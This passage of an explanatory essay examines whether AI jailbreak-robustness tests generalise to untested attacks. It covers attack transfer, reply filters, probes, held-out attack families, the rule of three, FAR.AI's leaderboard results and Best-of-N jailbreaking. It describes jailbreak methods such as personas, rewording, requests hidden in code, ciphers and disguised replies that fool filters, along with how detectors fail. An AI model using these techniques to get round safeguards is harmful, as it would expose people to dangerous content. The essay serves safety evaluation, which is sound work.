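where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input x, and w turns that representation into an output. A second network can use the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^{T}w$, for some invertible matrix Q, and give exactly the same output for every input. Any change to the input then affects both networks equally. But adding δ to the internal representation shifts the first network's output by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$, and these are usually different.

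Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that images act on these models much like changes to the internal representation, while text acts as ordinary input. As evidence, they computed text jailbreaks on pairs of models from the family that Schaeffer and colleagues had mainly used. The jailbreaks transferred to other models in the family, with success rates from 0% to 100%.

An image that fails on a second model is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe with images. The image may fail only because the two models represent images differently, and an attacker could compute a new one for the second model, as Schaeffer and colleagues did successfully for every model they attacked. A photo of a plainly written request needs no such computation. The experiment also compared different models on the same channel, so it doesn't tell a developer with a text result what happens when the same model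 is attacked through another channel.

The result suggests that attackers can't easily reuse images computed on open models against a closed one. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly left open whether such attacks exist, and later work found some. *Defense-to-Attack* (2025) used image changes computed on three open models to raise the success rate against Gemini from 5% to between 45% and 50% on one set of requests.

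### Which channels a deployment can close

Passing a test with typed text doesn't show that a system is safe when requests arrive any other way, such as through photos, video, speech, files or web pages, or that it won't cause harm through tool calls. The simplest remedy is to leave out the channels that a product doesn't need. The publisher's chatbot can discuss novels through a text box, and if it accepts no uploads and has no tools, nobody has to test it with photos of handwriting. The publisher has to close the channel everywhere, however, because removing the upload button from the website achieves little if the phone app still has one.

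A voice service can transcribe speech and pass only the transcript to the model, so that tone and noise don't reach the model. Results for text then apply to the extent that the transcripts resemble the text the developer tested.

The developer of a specialised agent can leave out risky tools or have a separate program block certain calls. Cartagena and Teixeira tested such a program and found no detectable change in how often models attempted forbidden calls. But with a neutral system prompt, the program reduced the share of runs that leaked private data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. A developer who relies on blocking therefore needs to test the blocking program, because the model may attempt forbidden calls as often as it did without it.

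Other products need these channels. A general assistant has to read photos if its customers expect it to, and a coding agent has to open files written by strangers. Their developers need to test each channel and, given the results for Gemini 3 Pro, combinations of channels. A developer who releases a model's weights can't close the tool channel, because anyone who downloads the model can connect it to tools.

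## When does robustness carry over, and why?

Closing a channel stops every attack that would have used it, including attacks nobody has thought of. In a channel that stays open, a safeguard might protect as broadly only if it responds to something all the variants have in common. The assumption that it does is the shared-cause premise, which held for the publisher who removed the last chapters and failed for the one who filtered the word "killed". Refusals alone don't establish the premise, so a developer has to look at how the safeguard works or run an experiment that could prove the premise wrong.

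### Filters that read only the answer

Suppose the publisher's filter sees only the chatbot's reply r and blocks it if it names a killer. An English question, a Portuguese question and a photo of a question may all lead the chatbot to write the same sentence. The filter then gives the same verdict each time, because nothing about the question q reaches it:

$$P(\text{block}\mid r, q) = P(\text{block}\mid r)$$

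The equation holds for a given reply, but changing the question often changes the reply. A user who asks in Portuguese usually gets an answer in Portuguese, and one who asks for a poem gets a poem. Testers should therefore feed the filter forbidden answers in many languages and formats. They can write these answers themselves or collect them from a model without safeguards, so they don't need a jailbreak to test the filter.

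A filter that reads only replies can miss a disguised one. If the reader assigns code names to the suspects in her question, a reply that uses those names reveals the ending to her without the filter recognizing it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes disguises of this kind that beat Anthropic's filter on replies. A classifier that judged each reply together with its question roughly halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities, though red-teamers found only 13 against the old system and 2 against the new one, so the difference could be due to chance. Reading the question also weakens the argument from shared cause. The verdict can now depend on how the attacker worded the question, so the equation no longer applies and testers have to vary both the question and the reply.

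### Does the model represent harm the same way in every form?

If all harmful requests shared some feature in a model's internal representation (a long list of numbers), a safeguard that acted on the feature would cover wordings and disguises that nobody had tested. Researchers look for such a feature by averaging the internal representation h over many harmful prompts and subtracting the average over harmless ones:

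$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The result is a direction, and the further a prompt lies along it, the more strongly the model represents the prompt as harmful.

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found early evidence that different jailbreaks share a mechanism. For each type of jailbreak, they computed the average difference in a model's internal state between prompts with and without it. They then subtracted one type's difference from that state while the model answered prompts that had succeeded with that type or another. On four older open models, 0% to 14% of these jailbreaks still worked on average, depending on the model and the difference subtracted, compared with 57% to 71% after subtracting a random vector of the same length. But the subtraction may simply make a model more likely to refuse, which could stop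 many attacks even if they work in different ways.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal representation as input, to predict which prompts would succeed. When the training data included every method, the probes were more than 80% accurate on three of five open models and at least 70% accurate on the other two. They then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training, one at a time. Average accuracy on the missing method was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing.

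A more recent experiment suggests how both results could be right. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured two directions in Llama-3.1-8B, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. Three successful attacks produced different signals at the end of the prompt. Giving the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal. Having another model reword the request suppressed harmfulness but not refusal, and hiding the request in computer code suppressed both. Once the model began to answer, the first two attacks produced strong harmfulness and refusal signals, much like those in an ordinary harmful answer, while the code attack produced weaker ones. Attacks with little in common in the prompt can thus look similar in the answer, and a filter on replies relies on that similarity.

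Some of the best evidence for shared representations comes from comparing models. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 requests and tested them on 20 open models, with ten responses to each prompt. They called two models similar if both placed the same harmless prompts close together in their internal representations. A jailbreak's strength on one model was always a good predictor of its success on another when the two were highly similar, but only sometimes when they were dissimilar.

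Angell and colleagues then made models more similar by training one to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts. This raised one pair's similarity from 0.28 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. Jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator worked better on the original model after this training, even though the imitator was not trained on any of the original's responses to harmful requests. The researchers conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, and not only gaps in safety training.

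If so, two variants that a model represents in nearly the same way should tend to succeed or fail together. Developers would then have a principled way to decide which tested variants can stand in for which untested ones. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it followed the same prompts from one model to another rather than comparing different variants on one model.

### When a detector learns the phrasing

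A probe that reads a model's internal representations can still respond to something other than what it was trained to detect. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven open models to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probes correctly classified more than 98% of new prompts from the same collections, but they detected between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts in two collections not used in training.

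Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by replacing the harmful content in each prompt and keeping its grammar, so that a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. Probes that responded to harm should have let these prompts through, but the probes flagged 63% to 92% of them. When the researchers reworded the harmless versions, the probes let 83% to 100% through, which showed that they had learned the phrasing of the requests in those collections.

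A developer can use the same method to check the shared-cause premise for any safeguard. One set of test prompts keeps the phrasing but removes the harm, and another keeps the harm but changes the phrasing. A safeguard that responds to harm will allow the first set and block the second. The publisher's word filter would get both sets wrong, because it would block a question about who "killed" the joke at dinner and allow one about who went to prison.

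### Training on generated variants

A developer who can't find a feature that all variants share can try to widen the range of attacks the safeguard recognises. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues studied how a developer who has seen one successful example of a new attack could block others of its kind. They used six attack strategies and had a language model write 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at different harmful requests. They then trained an input filter on the imitations and on harmless prompts.

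Averaged over three models, the filter reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% on new prompts that used the same variants as the examples, and by 93.6% on variants absent from the examples. It hardly increased refusals of harmless messages. Without the imitations, the average success rate over both kinds of test was 12%, and with all 1,000 it was about 1.3%. Another defence, which had a model write text-matching rules, worked well on familiar variants but lost much more of its effect on unfamiliar ones.

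The "unseen" variants all came from the six attack strategies used in training. For attacks that put a request into a cipher, the filter was trained on two encodings and tested on a third. For attacks that fill the prompt with examples of bad behaviour, the unseen variant had more examples than the training variants. The 93.6% result is therefore good evidence that robustness can spread within an attack family, but it provides no evidence about strategies absent from training.

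Later experiments show that robustness can carry over widely or stop abruptly. Neuwinger and colleagues trained refusal in 43 languages, and it carried over to most of the 16 languages they left out. Chua and colleagues trained two small models to refuse a public set of harmful requests, then tested them with four kinds of attack. They also tried their own method, HARC, which uses the same data and trains the model's harmfulness and refusal signals to rise together. The table shows attack success rates.

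| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B: original | Refusal training | HARC | Qwen-2.5-7B: original | Refusal training | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording by another model | 47.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% | 74.8% | 15.7% | 14.0% |
| Persuasion | 65.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 72.8% | 27.5% | 4.0% |
| Nested fiction | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 63.7% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Request hidden in code | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 50.5% | 34.0% |

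Refusal training greatly reduced three kinds of attack but made both models more vulnerable to the fourth. A developer who looked only at Llama's average, which fell from 43.0% to 15.7%, would have missed this. HARC did only slightly better on the code attack. Chua and colleagues explain that HARC strengthens an existing harmfulness signal, and there was little signal to strengthen because the models represented requests hidden in code much like harmless prompts. The tests used static attacks, and an attacker who knew about HARC might look for other prompts that produce no signal.

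### The same problem in image classifiers

Researchers saw this pattern years earlier in programs that label images. An attacker can fool such a program by altering an image in ways a person would barely notice. The usual defence was to train the program on altered images, but attackers can alter an image in many ways, such as changing every pixel slightly, changing a few pixels a lot, or rotating the picture.

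*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang et al., 2019) tested trained classifiers against 32 attacks of five types. Robustness to one type didn't always bring robustness to another, and sometimes reduced it. The result also depended on the size of the alterations, so testing at only one size could mislead about whether robustness had carried over.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that for some simple kinds of data, a trade-off between robustness to different types of attack is unavoidable. A classifier for such data can rely either on one strong clue or on thousands of faint ones. An attacker who changes every pixel slightly can wipe out all the faint clues but can't reverse the strong one, while an attacker who changes a few pixels a lot can reverse the strong clue but can't reach enough of the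 faint ones. Training against the first attacker therefore teaches the classifier to rely on the strong clue, which makes it vulnerable to the second.

Later researchers mostly responded by training against several types of alteration at once, as in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019). This covers each type directly instead of relying on transfer between them. The proof doesn't apply to language models, which may have access to clues to harmful intent that no rewording can remove. But it shows that a gain against one attack can cause a loss against another, as happened with the requests hidden in code.

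### Leaving out a whole attack family

A developer can test the shared-cause premise by keeping one attack family out of development and then measuring how well the safeguard handles it. This test is much more demanding than the usual practice of setting aside random prompts. The table shows what each method would mean for a publisher who trains a filter to recognise questions about endings.

| What the publisher leaves out of training | Example | What a good result supports |
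|---|---|---|
| Some prompts | Train on most of the French and Portuguese questions, test on the rest | The filter recognises new questions of the same kinds |
| Some variants of a family | Train on French, test on Portuguese | The filter recognises other translations |
| A whole family | Train on no translations, test on all of them | The filter can recognise families it has not met |

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured the difference with probes trained on 18 collections of malicious and harmless prompts. The score was the chance that a probe rates a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes scored 0.997 on new prompts from familiar collections and 0.912 on prompts from entirely new collections. Many collections were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could do well by learning where a prompt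 came from. A separate classifier identified the source correctly 96.6% of the time.

Leaving one collection out of training can still leave a similar one in. Two of Fomin's collections contained plain harmful requests. The probes labelled 71% of these requests correctly when he left out one collection at a time, but only 45% when he left out both. For jailbreaks, leaving out both collections instead of one made almost no difference (69.8% compared with 70.8%), probably because the two jailbreak collections had less in common.

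Harmless data needs to be held out too. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes a test of detectors for attacks on AI agents that holds out one of seven attack families at a time. The test also holds out the harmless sessions from the same computers, so that a detector can't score well by recognising the computer.

Safeguards sometimes pass such tests. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports that a detector for attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions caught 99.98% of attacks from families missing from its training, with no false alarms. All four families had the same goal, which makes a shared cause plausible. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports average scores of 0.968 to 0.982, on the same scale as Fomin's, for a detector built without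 examples of any particular attack and tested on five attacks that use images and text.

The number of families matters more in these tests than the number of prompts. Thousands of prompts from four families can measure each family precisely, but they provide only four observations of how a safeguard handles a new family. A large collection can also have less variety than its labels indicate. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) found that the prompts in one published attack set shared a single underlying request and differed mainly in the string of characters at the end, so it built a replacement with 850 different requests. Developers should report each family separately, since the next attack may resemble the family that the safeguard handled worst.

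### Tuning on the test set

All these tests lose their value if the developer uses the results to improve the safeguard and then reports results on the same prompts. Part of the problem is luck. Suppose a filter misses 10% of attacks from a family, and the developer tests it on 100 of them with a pass mark of at most 5 misses. The filter has about a 5.8% chance of passing. If the developer builds 20 versions, all equally poor, and keeps the one with the best result, the chance that it passes is

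$$1 - (1 - 0.058)^{20} \approx 70\%$$

This assumes that the versions miss different prompts. If they made the same mistakes, luck would inflate the best version's score less, but would still inflate it. A good score on the same 100 prompts is strong evidence that a single filter isn't poor, but almost no evidence when the filter was chosen as the best of 20.

Fomin's study contains a mild example. A probe can read any of a model's layers, the successive stages of its processing. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes labelled about 72% to 82% of prompts correctly in left-out collections, depending on the layer and position. To compare models, Fomin chose each model's layer using results on those same collections. This probably makes the probes look slightly better on unfamiliar data than they are, so the true drop from familiar data may be larger than he reports.

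Repairing a filter after it fails a held-out test weakens the test's value as evidence more than luck does. Say the publisher leaves photos out of development, finds that the filter misses most photographed questions, and adds a component that reads text in images. The filter now passes the photo test. The publisher has fixed a real weakness, but the new result shows only that the repair works on photos. The only result that showed how the filter handles a family its designers hadn't prepared for was the earlier failure. To measure that again, the publisher needs another family that hasn't influenced the design, including the choice of thresholds and layers. The number of known attack families is limited, and designers will have read about most of them, so a developer who wants to make this argument more than once should have someone outside the design team keep a few in reserve.

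## What can a count of failed attacks prove?

A developer who can't explain why a safeguard should hold against untested attack variants can still count how often the tested ones fail. If the tester drew the tested variants at random from a defined population, the count supports a claim about the rest of that population.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a share p of the variants in some population gets past a safeguard. A variant drawn at random fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely such a run of failures becomes. Setting its probability to 5% and solving for p gives

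$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After n random draws without a success, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the publisher draws 200 of last year's questions at random and none gets the chatbot to reveal an ending, the bound is 1.5%. If readers asked a million questions last year, as many as 15,000 of them could have revealed an ending. A bound ten times lower requires ten times as many draws.

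The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If the true success rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such tests would end without a successful attack. The 95% is not the probability that one particular system is below the bound. That probability would also depend on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

### A thousand random jailbreaks

Timm, Struppek and colleagues, who work with the research nonprofit FAR.AI, came fairly close to these conditions in *AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026). They broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks. Of these, 23 are core strategies, which carry the harmful request, for example inside a role-play or an unfinished document. Another 21 add something to the attack, such as a persona or an appeal to false authority. 17 transform the content, for example by encoding it or turning it into an image, and 6 are fixed follow-up messages.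 Even with at most one transformation per attack, there are more than 100 million valid combinations.

Nobody could run them all, so Timm and colleagues tested 1,500. They divided 1,000 of these evenly among the core strategies and chose the other ingredients at random. One experienced red-teamer designed the remaining 500, also divided evenly among the core strategies, using ingredients that tend to work in practice.

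They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. Running every variant on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so they tested in three stages. A variant had to succeed on 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then on half of 24 new ones, then on three quarters of all 72. If the graders make no mistakes, an attack that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage, so the early screening loses few universal jailbreaks.

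| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert variants | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The previous Claude and GPT flagships, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had no universal jailbreaks either. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since July.

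For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 0 successes among 1,000 random variants gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the share of variants that succeed, by the rule of three. In a space of 100 million variants, up to about 300,000 could still be universal jailbreaks. Lowering that limit to 300 would require testing a million random variants without a success.

The figure of 300,000 is only a rough guide, because the random pool gave each core strategy the same share, while some strategies may allow far more valid combinations than others. The 0.3% bound applies to the average over the 23 strategies. Each strategy had only about 43 random variants, so the bound for any one of them is about 7%. Neither bound covers a new core strategy that an attacker might invent.

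### Random variants and expert ones

The results for Grok 4.5 show how much the bound depends on the sampling method. Allowing for sampling error, between 5% and 8% of random variants are universal jailbreaks for this model. Among variants the red-teamer designed from the same 67 building blocks, the rate was 77%. If a developer reported that at most 8% of variants break Grok 4.5, that figure would be accurate for random combinations but almost ten times too low for the variants an experienced attacker would choose.

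Timm and colleagues traced the gap to the choice of ingredients. The red-teamer relied on a few that raise the success rate, while the random variants often included ones that do nothing or lower it. For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, random variants did best in the same domains as expert variants (a rank correlation of 0.93 over ten combinations of model and domain). They conclude that expertise makes attacks more effective against weak points that random search already reveals. But the correlation comes only from the two models that broke, so it can't show whether an expert could find a weak point where random search had found none. A clean result from random search would be reassuring about experts too if the pattern held for every model.

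The 500 failed expert variants are more direct evidence about Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. However, we can't apply the rule of three again to put the success rate of expert variants below 0.6%, because these 500 are not a random sample of what experts might write. One person designed them all, without tuning them to any particular model, so any idea that person overlooked is missing from all of them.

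### Successes that the graders missed

The rule of three also assumes that the tester recognises a success. Timm and colleagues used three automated graders and counted a response as a success only if it met all three criteria. People labelled 600 responses to check the graders. The graders counted 2.3% of real failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes.

These misses make the 75% threshold much harder to reach. If the graders miss 23.6% of successes on every attack, an attack that works on 85% of requests will score about 65% on average and will usually fall below the threshold. An attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to average 75%. The 0.3% bound therefore applies to attacks that the graders would record as universal, and more than 0.3% of variants could actually work on three quarters of requests.

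The test found no universal biology jailbreak on any of the four models. The likelier reason is that the companies' filters blocked 81% to 100% of plain biology requests before the model wrote anything, but grading errors might also help explain it. The graders missed 33% of real successes in biology, and at that rate even an attack that always worked would average only 67%. However, the older Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks in biology, which suggests that the graders miss fewer successes when an attack is strong and the answers are complete.

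The 23.6% miss rate is uncertain. It comes entirely from responses by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, and the people who checked them sampled roughly equal numbers of responses that the graders had marked as successes and failures. If marked failures made up more than about half of the full test, the sample included too few of the responses where graders could have missed a success, and the true miss rate was higher.

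Nobody measured how often the graders missed successful attacks on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. People labeled 100 responses each from the older Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 but found no successful attacks among them, so those labels can't be used to estimate a miss rate. Grading errors may matter less for Fable 5, because its filters blocked every plain request in all five domains, and a blocked request produces no answer to misjudge. GPT-5.6 Sol's filters blocked at most 20% of plain requests about chemicals, explosives, or radiological and nuclear threats, so its results in those domains depend more on the graders.

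### What a jailbreak costs

The costs for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the table are what Timm and colleagues spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. An appendix gives a second estimate, for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak and tries the variants in random order. This attacker tests each variant on 8 requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and otherwise tests it on about 100 requests to confirm that it works. Outside biology, finding a universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro this way would cost an estimated $307 to $581, depending on the domain. Without the 8-request check, it would cost $1,900 to $6,200.

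Neither calculation works when there are no successes to divide by, so the appendix uses the rule of three instead. If at most 3 variants in 1,000 work, an attacker has to try at least 333 on average before finding one. In simplified form, the bound is

$$\text{average cost} \;\ge\; c \times k \times \frac{n}{3}$$

where c is the price of one attempt, k is the average number of attempts spent on each variant, and n is the number of variants in the test. The published bound is $14,200.

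This is a bound on the average cost, and some attackers will spend less. If 0.3% of variants work, about 9% of attackers will find a working one within their first 33 variants, at roughly a tenth of the average cost. Under the formula, a larger test with no successes would raise the bound even if the model hadn't changed.

The figure is the same $14,200 in all twelve combinations of model and domain where the test found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5, the cheapest model to break in other domains. It is better read as a limit on what this test could show than as a measure of any one model's strength. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, restricts the claim to attackers who search in this way and adds that the result is "not a certificate of safety".

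### Many attempts at one request

A tester also has to decide what counts as one trial. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent 159 plain harmful requests once each to Gemini 1.5 Pro and got no harmful answers. If those requests were a random sample, the rule of three would put the share of such requests that the model answers on a single plain attempt below about 1.9%. They then sent up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of each request, and the model answered 50% of the requests at least once. Both results can hold because the 1.9% bound covers only a person who asks once, not one who keeps trying.

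Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the plain requests on the first attempt, 41% within 100 altered copies and 78% within 10,000. Altering the requests helped much more than repeating them. On GPT-4o, trying 500 altered copies of each request succeeded on 56% of requests, 22 times the rate for 500 repeats of the plain request. Chance also played a part, since a copy that had worked once worked again only about 20% of the time.

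If request i gets a harmful answer with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, the expected share of m requests that N attempts unlock is

$$\text{ASR}(N) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-p_i)^N\right]$$

If every request had the same per-attempt success probability $p_i$, Sonnet's 41% attack success rate after 100 attempts would imply more than 99% after 1,000. The actual rate was 78% after 10,000, because some requests succeed quickly and others fail for thousands of attempts. An average per-attempt success rate is therefore not enough to predict how often a persistent attacker will succeed.

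Hughes and colleagues found that the curves roughly followed a power law, $-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$. When they fitted it to the first 1,000 text attempts, it predicted the success rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. It consistently underestimated the rate for the models that were easiest to break, which is worse for a safety claim than overestimating it.

Later work gives reasons to be cautious about extending these curves further. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) notes that Hughes and colleagues stopped sampling each request at its first success, so the data don't come from a fixed number of independent attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that the success rate doesn't follow a clean power law.

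Models have become much harder to break since 2024, but attackers can make up for a low success rate by trying many times. In Gray Swan's public competition in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Against GPT-6.1 Terra, the most resistant model, 0.3% of attempts succeeded, or about one in 330. The successful attacks were not necessarily universal jailbreaks, so this rate isn't comparable with FAR.AI's bound. Even so, a success rate too low to appear reliably in a few hundred trials can produce many failures in use.

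### Forecasting rare failures

A count of zero successful attacks doesn't show how close the system came to failing. The system may refuse two requests in a test even though it would give a harmful answer to one of them once in a hundred tries and to the other once in a million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast failures too rare to show up in a small test.

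They first measure p, the probability that a query gets the harmful output, for each query in the test. They convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads very small probabilities out. They then take the ten queries with the highest scores and fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. If Q(n) is the score that one query in n reaches, the line is

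$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b$$

Extending the line gives a forecast for the worst query in a much larger set. Suppose that one query in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance ($10^{-6}$) of getting a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance ($10^{-4}$). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and on a straight line it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. This gives a forecast of about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. A tester who sent 1,000 of these queries once each would almost certainly see no failures, and so would have no warning of these higher risks.

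Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024 and early 2025. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast how likely the worst of 90,000 queries was to produce harmful output, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% of all forecasts were too low. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easier to compute than the probability that the model gives any useful answer. In a smaller test that looked for a telltale word anywhere in the answer, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

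The method extracts more information from a sample than the rule of three does, but it needs the extra assumption that the line continues beyond the data. Jones and colleagues tested this only on sets up to about a thousand times larger than the sample. They also assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries and that attackers don't adapt. A developer who samples English questions can forecast the worst of a million similar English questions, but would need other evidence for questions in Zulu.

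### Kinds of attack that haven't turned up

Another statistical method estimates how much of a population belongs to kinds that the sample has missed. The mathematician Alan Turing devised it for wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. If n random draws include $f_1$ kinds that appear exactly once, then

$$P(\text{next draw is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

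If we remove one draw from the sample at random, the chance that no remaining draw is of the same kind is exactly $f_1/n$. The next draw is in nearly the same position as the removed one, so $f_1/n$ estimates the chance that it will be of a new kind.

Suppose the publisher samples last year's records for 500 attempts to get an ending and sorts them into 40 kinds of trick, 15 of which appear only once. About 3% (15 of 500) of the remaining attempts in the records should then be of kinds the publisher hasn't seen. This figure doesn't show how many new kinds there are or whether any of them work. It also depends on how finely the publisher sorts the attempts, since broader categories leave fewer kinds that appear only once.

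Good-Turing estimation can't show that FAR.AI's list of core strategies is complete. Each of the 23 appears about 43 times among the random variants, so none appears exactly once, and the formula gives a zero probability that the next attack uses an unlisted strategy. But the strategies appear equally often because the testers divided the variants equally, so the result doesn't reflect what attackers use. To get an estimate that does, a developer would need attacks from outside, such as those in a bounty programme or in real traffic. Even then, the estimate would cover only further attacks from the same source, and not strategies that people invent later because the old ones have stopped working.

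### How low a failure rate can testing establish?

Safety engineers faced the same problem with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, consider a program that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. For an observer who starts with no opinion about its failure rate, they calculate that the probability of a further t hours without failure is

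$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. One common requirement for passenger aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. For an even chance of running that long without a failure, a program would first need a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years on one machine. If the same reasoning is applied to requests instead of hours, a chatbot that has passed 1,000 random tests has about a 0.1% chance of handling the next million requests without a failure.

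An observer who already has good reason to think the program reliable can conclude more, but most of the confidence then comes from that earlier reason. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of engineers who need a program to have even odds of lasting a million hours but will test it for only a thousand. They would essentially have to believe that the program met this requirement before they started testing. For an AI safeguard, the earlier reason would have to be something like evidence of a shared cause.

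Engineers can build a physical structure to withstand more stress than it will meet, and then trust it under ordinary conditions. Littlewood and Strigini also explain why this reasoning doesn't work well for software. It requires a known kind of stress and a system that responds to it smoothly, and software usually meets neither condition. This is a problem for the harder-test premise. A model that refuses an elaborate jailbreak may still answer a plain question in the past tense, because the two prompts aren't on a single scale of difficulty.

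Littlewood and Strigini advise designing the larger system so that its safety doesn't depend on extremely reliable software. British guidelines for nuclear plants, for example, never allowed engineers to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. An AI developer could similarly rely on identity checks and account bans as well as refusals. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that backups help less than one might expect, because inputs that defeat one version of a program tend to be difficult for the others too.

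### Attackers who learn from failure

Jailbreakers search for rare dangerous inputs, whereas aircraft software encounters them by chance. An adaptive attacker uses each response to choose the next attempt, so the attempts are not independent draws with a constant chance of success.

A lock with eight dials of ten digits has 100 million combinations, about as many as the smallest estimate of FAR.AI's space. A thief who tries 1,000 at random will almost certainly fail. But if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a second thief who listens for the clicks can open the lock in at most 80 steps. The first thief's failures are no evidence about whether the lock would stop the second, because the proportion of combinations that open it matters much less once a thief can hear the clicks.

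Timm and colleagues left adaptive attacks out of their test because searching against a live model is too expensive to repeat across so many variants and requests. They note that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. Adaptive attackers have beaten defences that had passed static tests. But iteration doesn't always help. In Conley and Chang's tests, all three Amazon models had lower attack success rates in conversations than on single messages.

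The rule of three still applies to adaptive attacks if the tester counts attackers instead of attempts. Suppose 20 red-teamers, drawn at random from a large pool of similar people, each spend 40 hours on a model without sharing their findings, and all of them fail. The upper bound on the share of the pool who would succeed in 40 hours is about 14%, regardless of how many prompts the 20 sent. In a group the size of Gray Swan's November competition, 14% is about 630 people.

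## Which arguments reach attacks that nobody ran?

If 20 randomly chosen red-teamers all fail, the result supports a claim about the pool they came from, but not about people outside it or methods that nobody in it has thought of. To make claims about those attacks, developers can use two of the other bridging premises. Coverage treats the tested attacks as stand-ins for all the attacks that matter, and a harder test infers from a strong attacker's failure that a weaker one would fail too. Neither requires random sampling, but without it, each needs some fact about the system or its attackers to justify the inference.

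### Lists of attack families

In the simplest coverage argument, the tester lists every known attack family, runs some variants from each, and concludes from the refusals that the system is safe. The argument assumes that the variants represent their families and that the list is complete. The tester can check the first assumption by running more variants, but running more variants from the same list can't show whether the list is complete.

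The argument works best when the developer controls what can go on the list. The publisher's list of file formats can be complete, because its own programmers wrote the code that determines which formats its chatbot accepts. But attackers invent framings and encodings, so a list of those can keep growing. Each new cipher adds an entry, for example, and better models add more because they can read encodings that earlier ones couldn't. Even a careful list, such as FAR.AI's 23 core strategies, includes only what people had thought of when they compiled it.

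Testing every possible input would make a list unnecessary, but nobody can do that. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are far more possible strings of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) than particles in the known universe.

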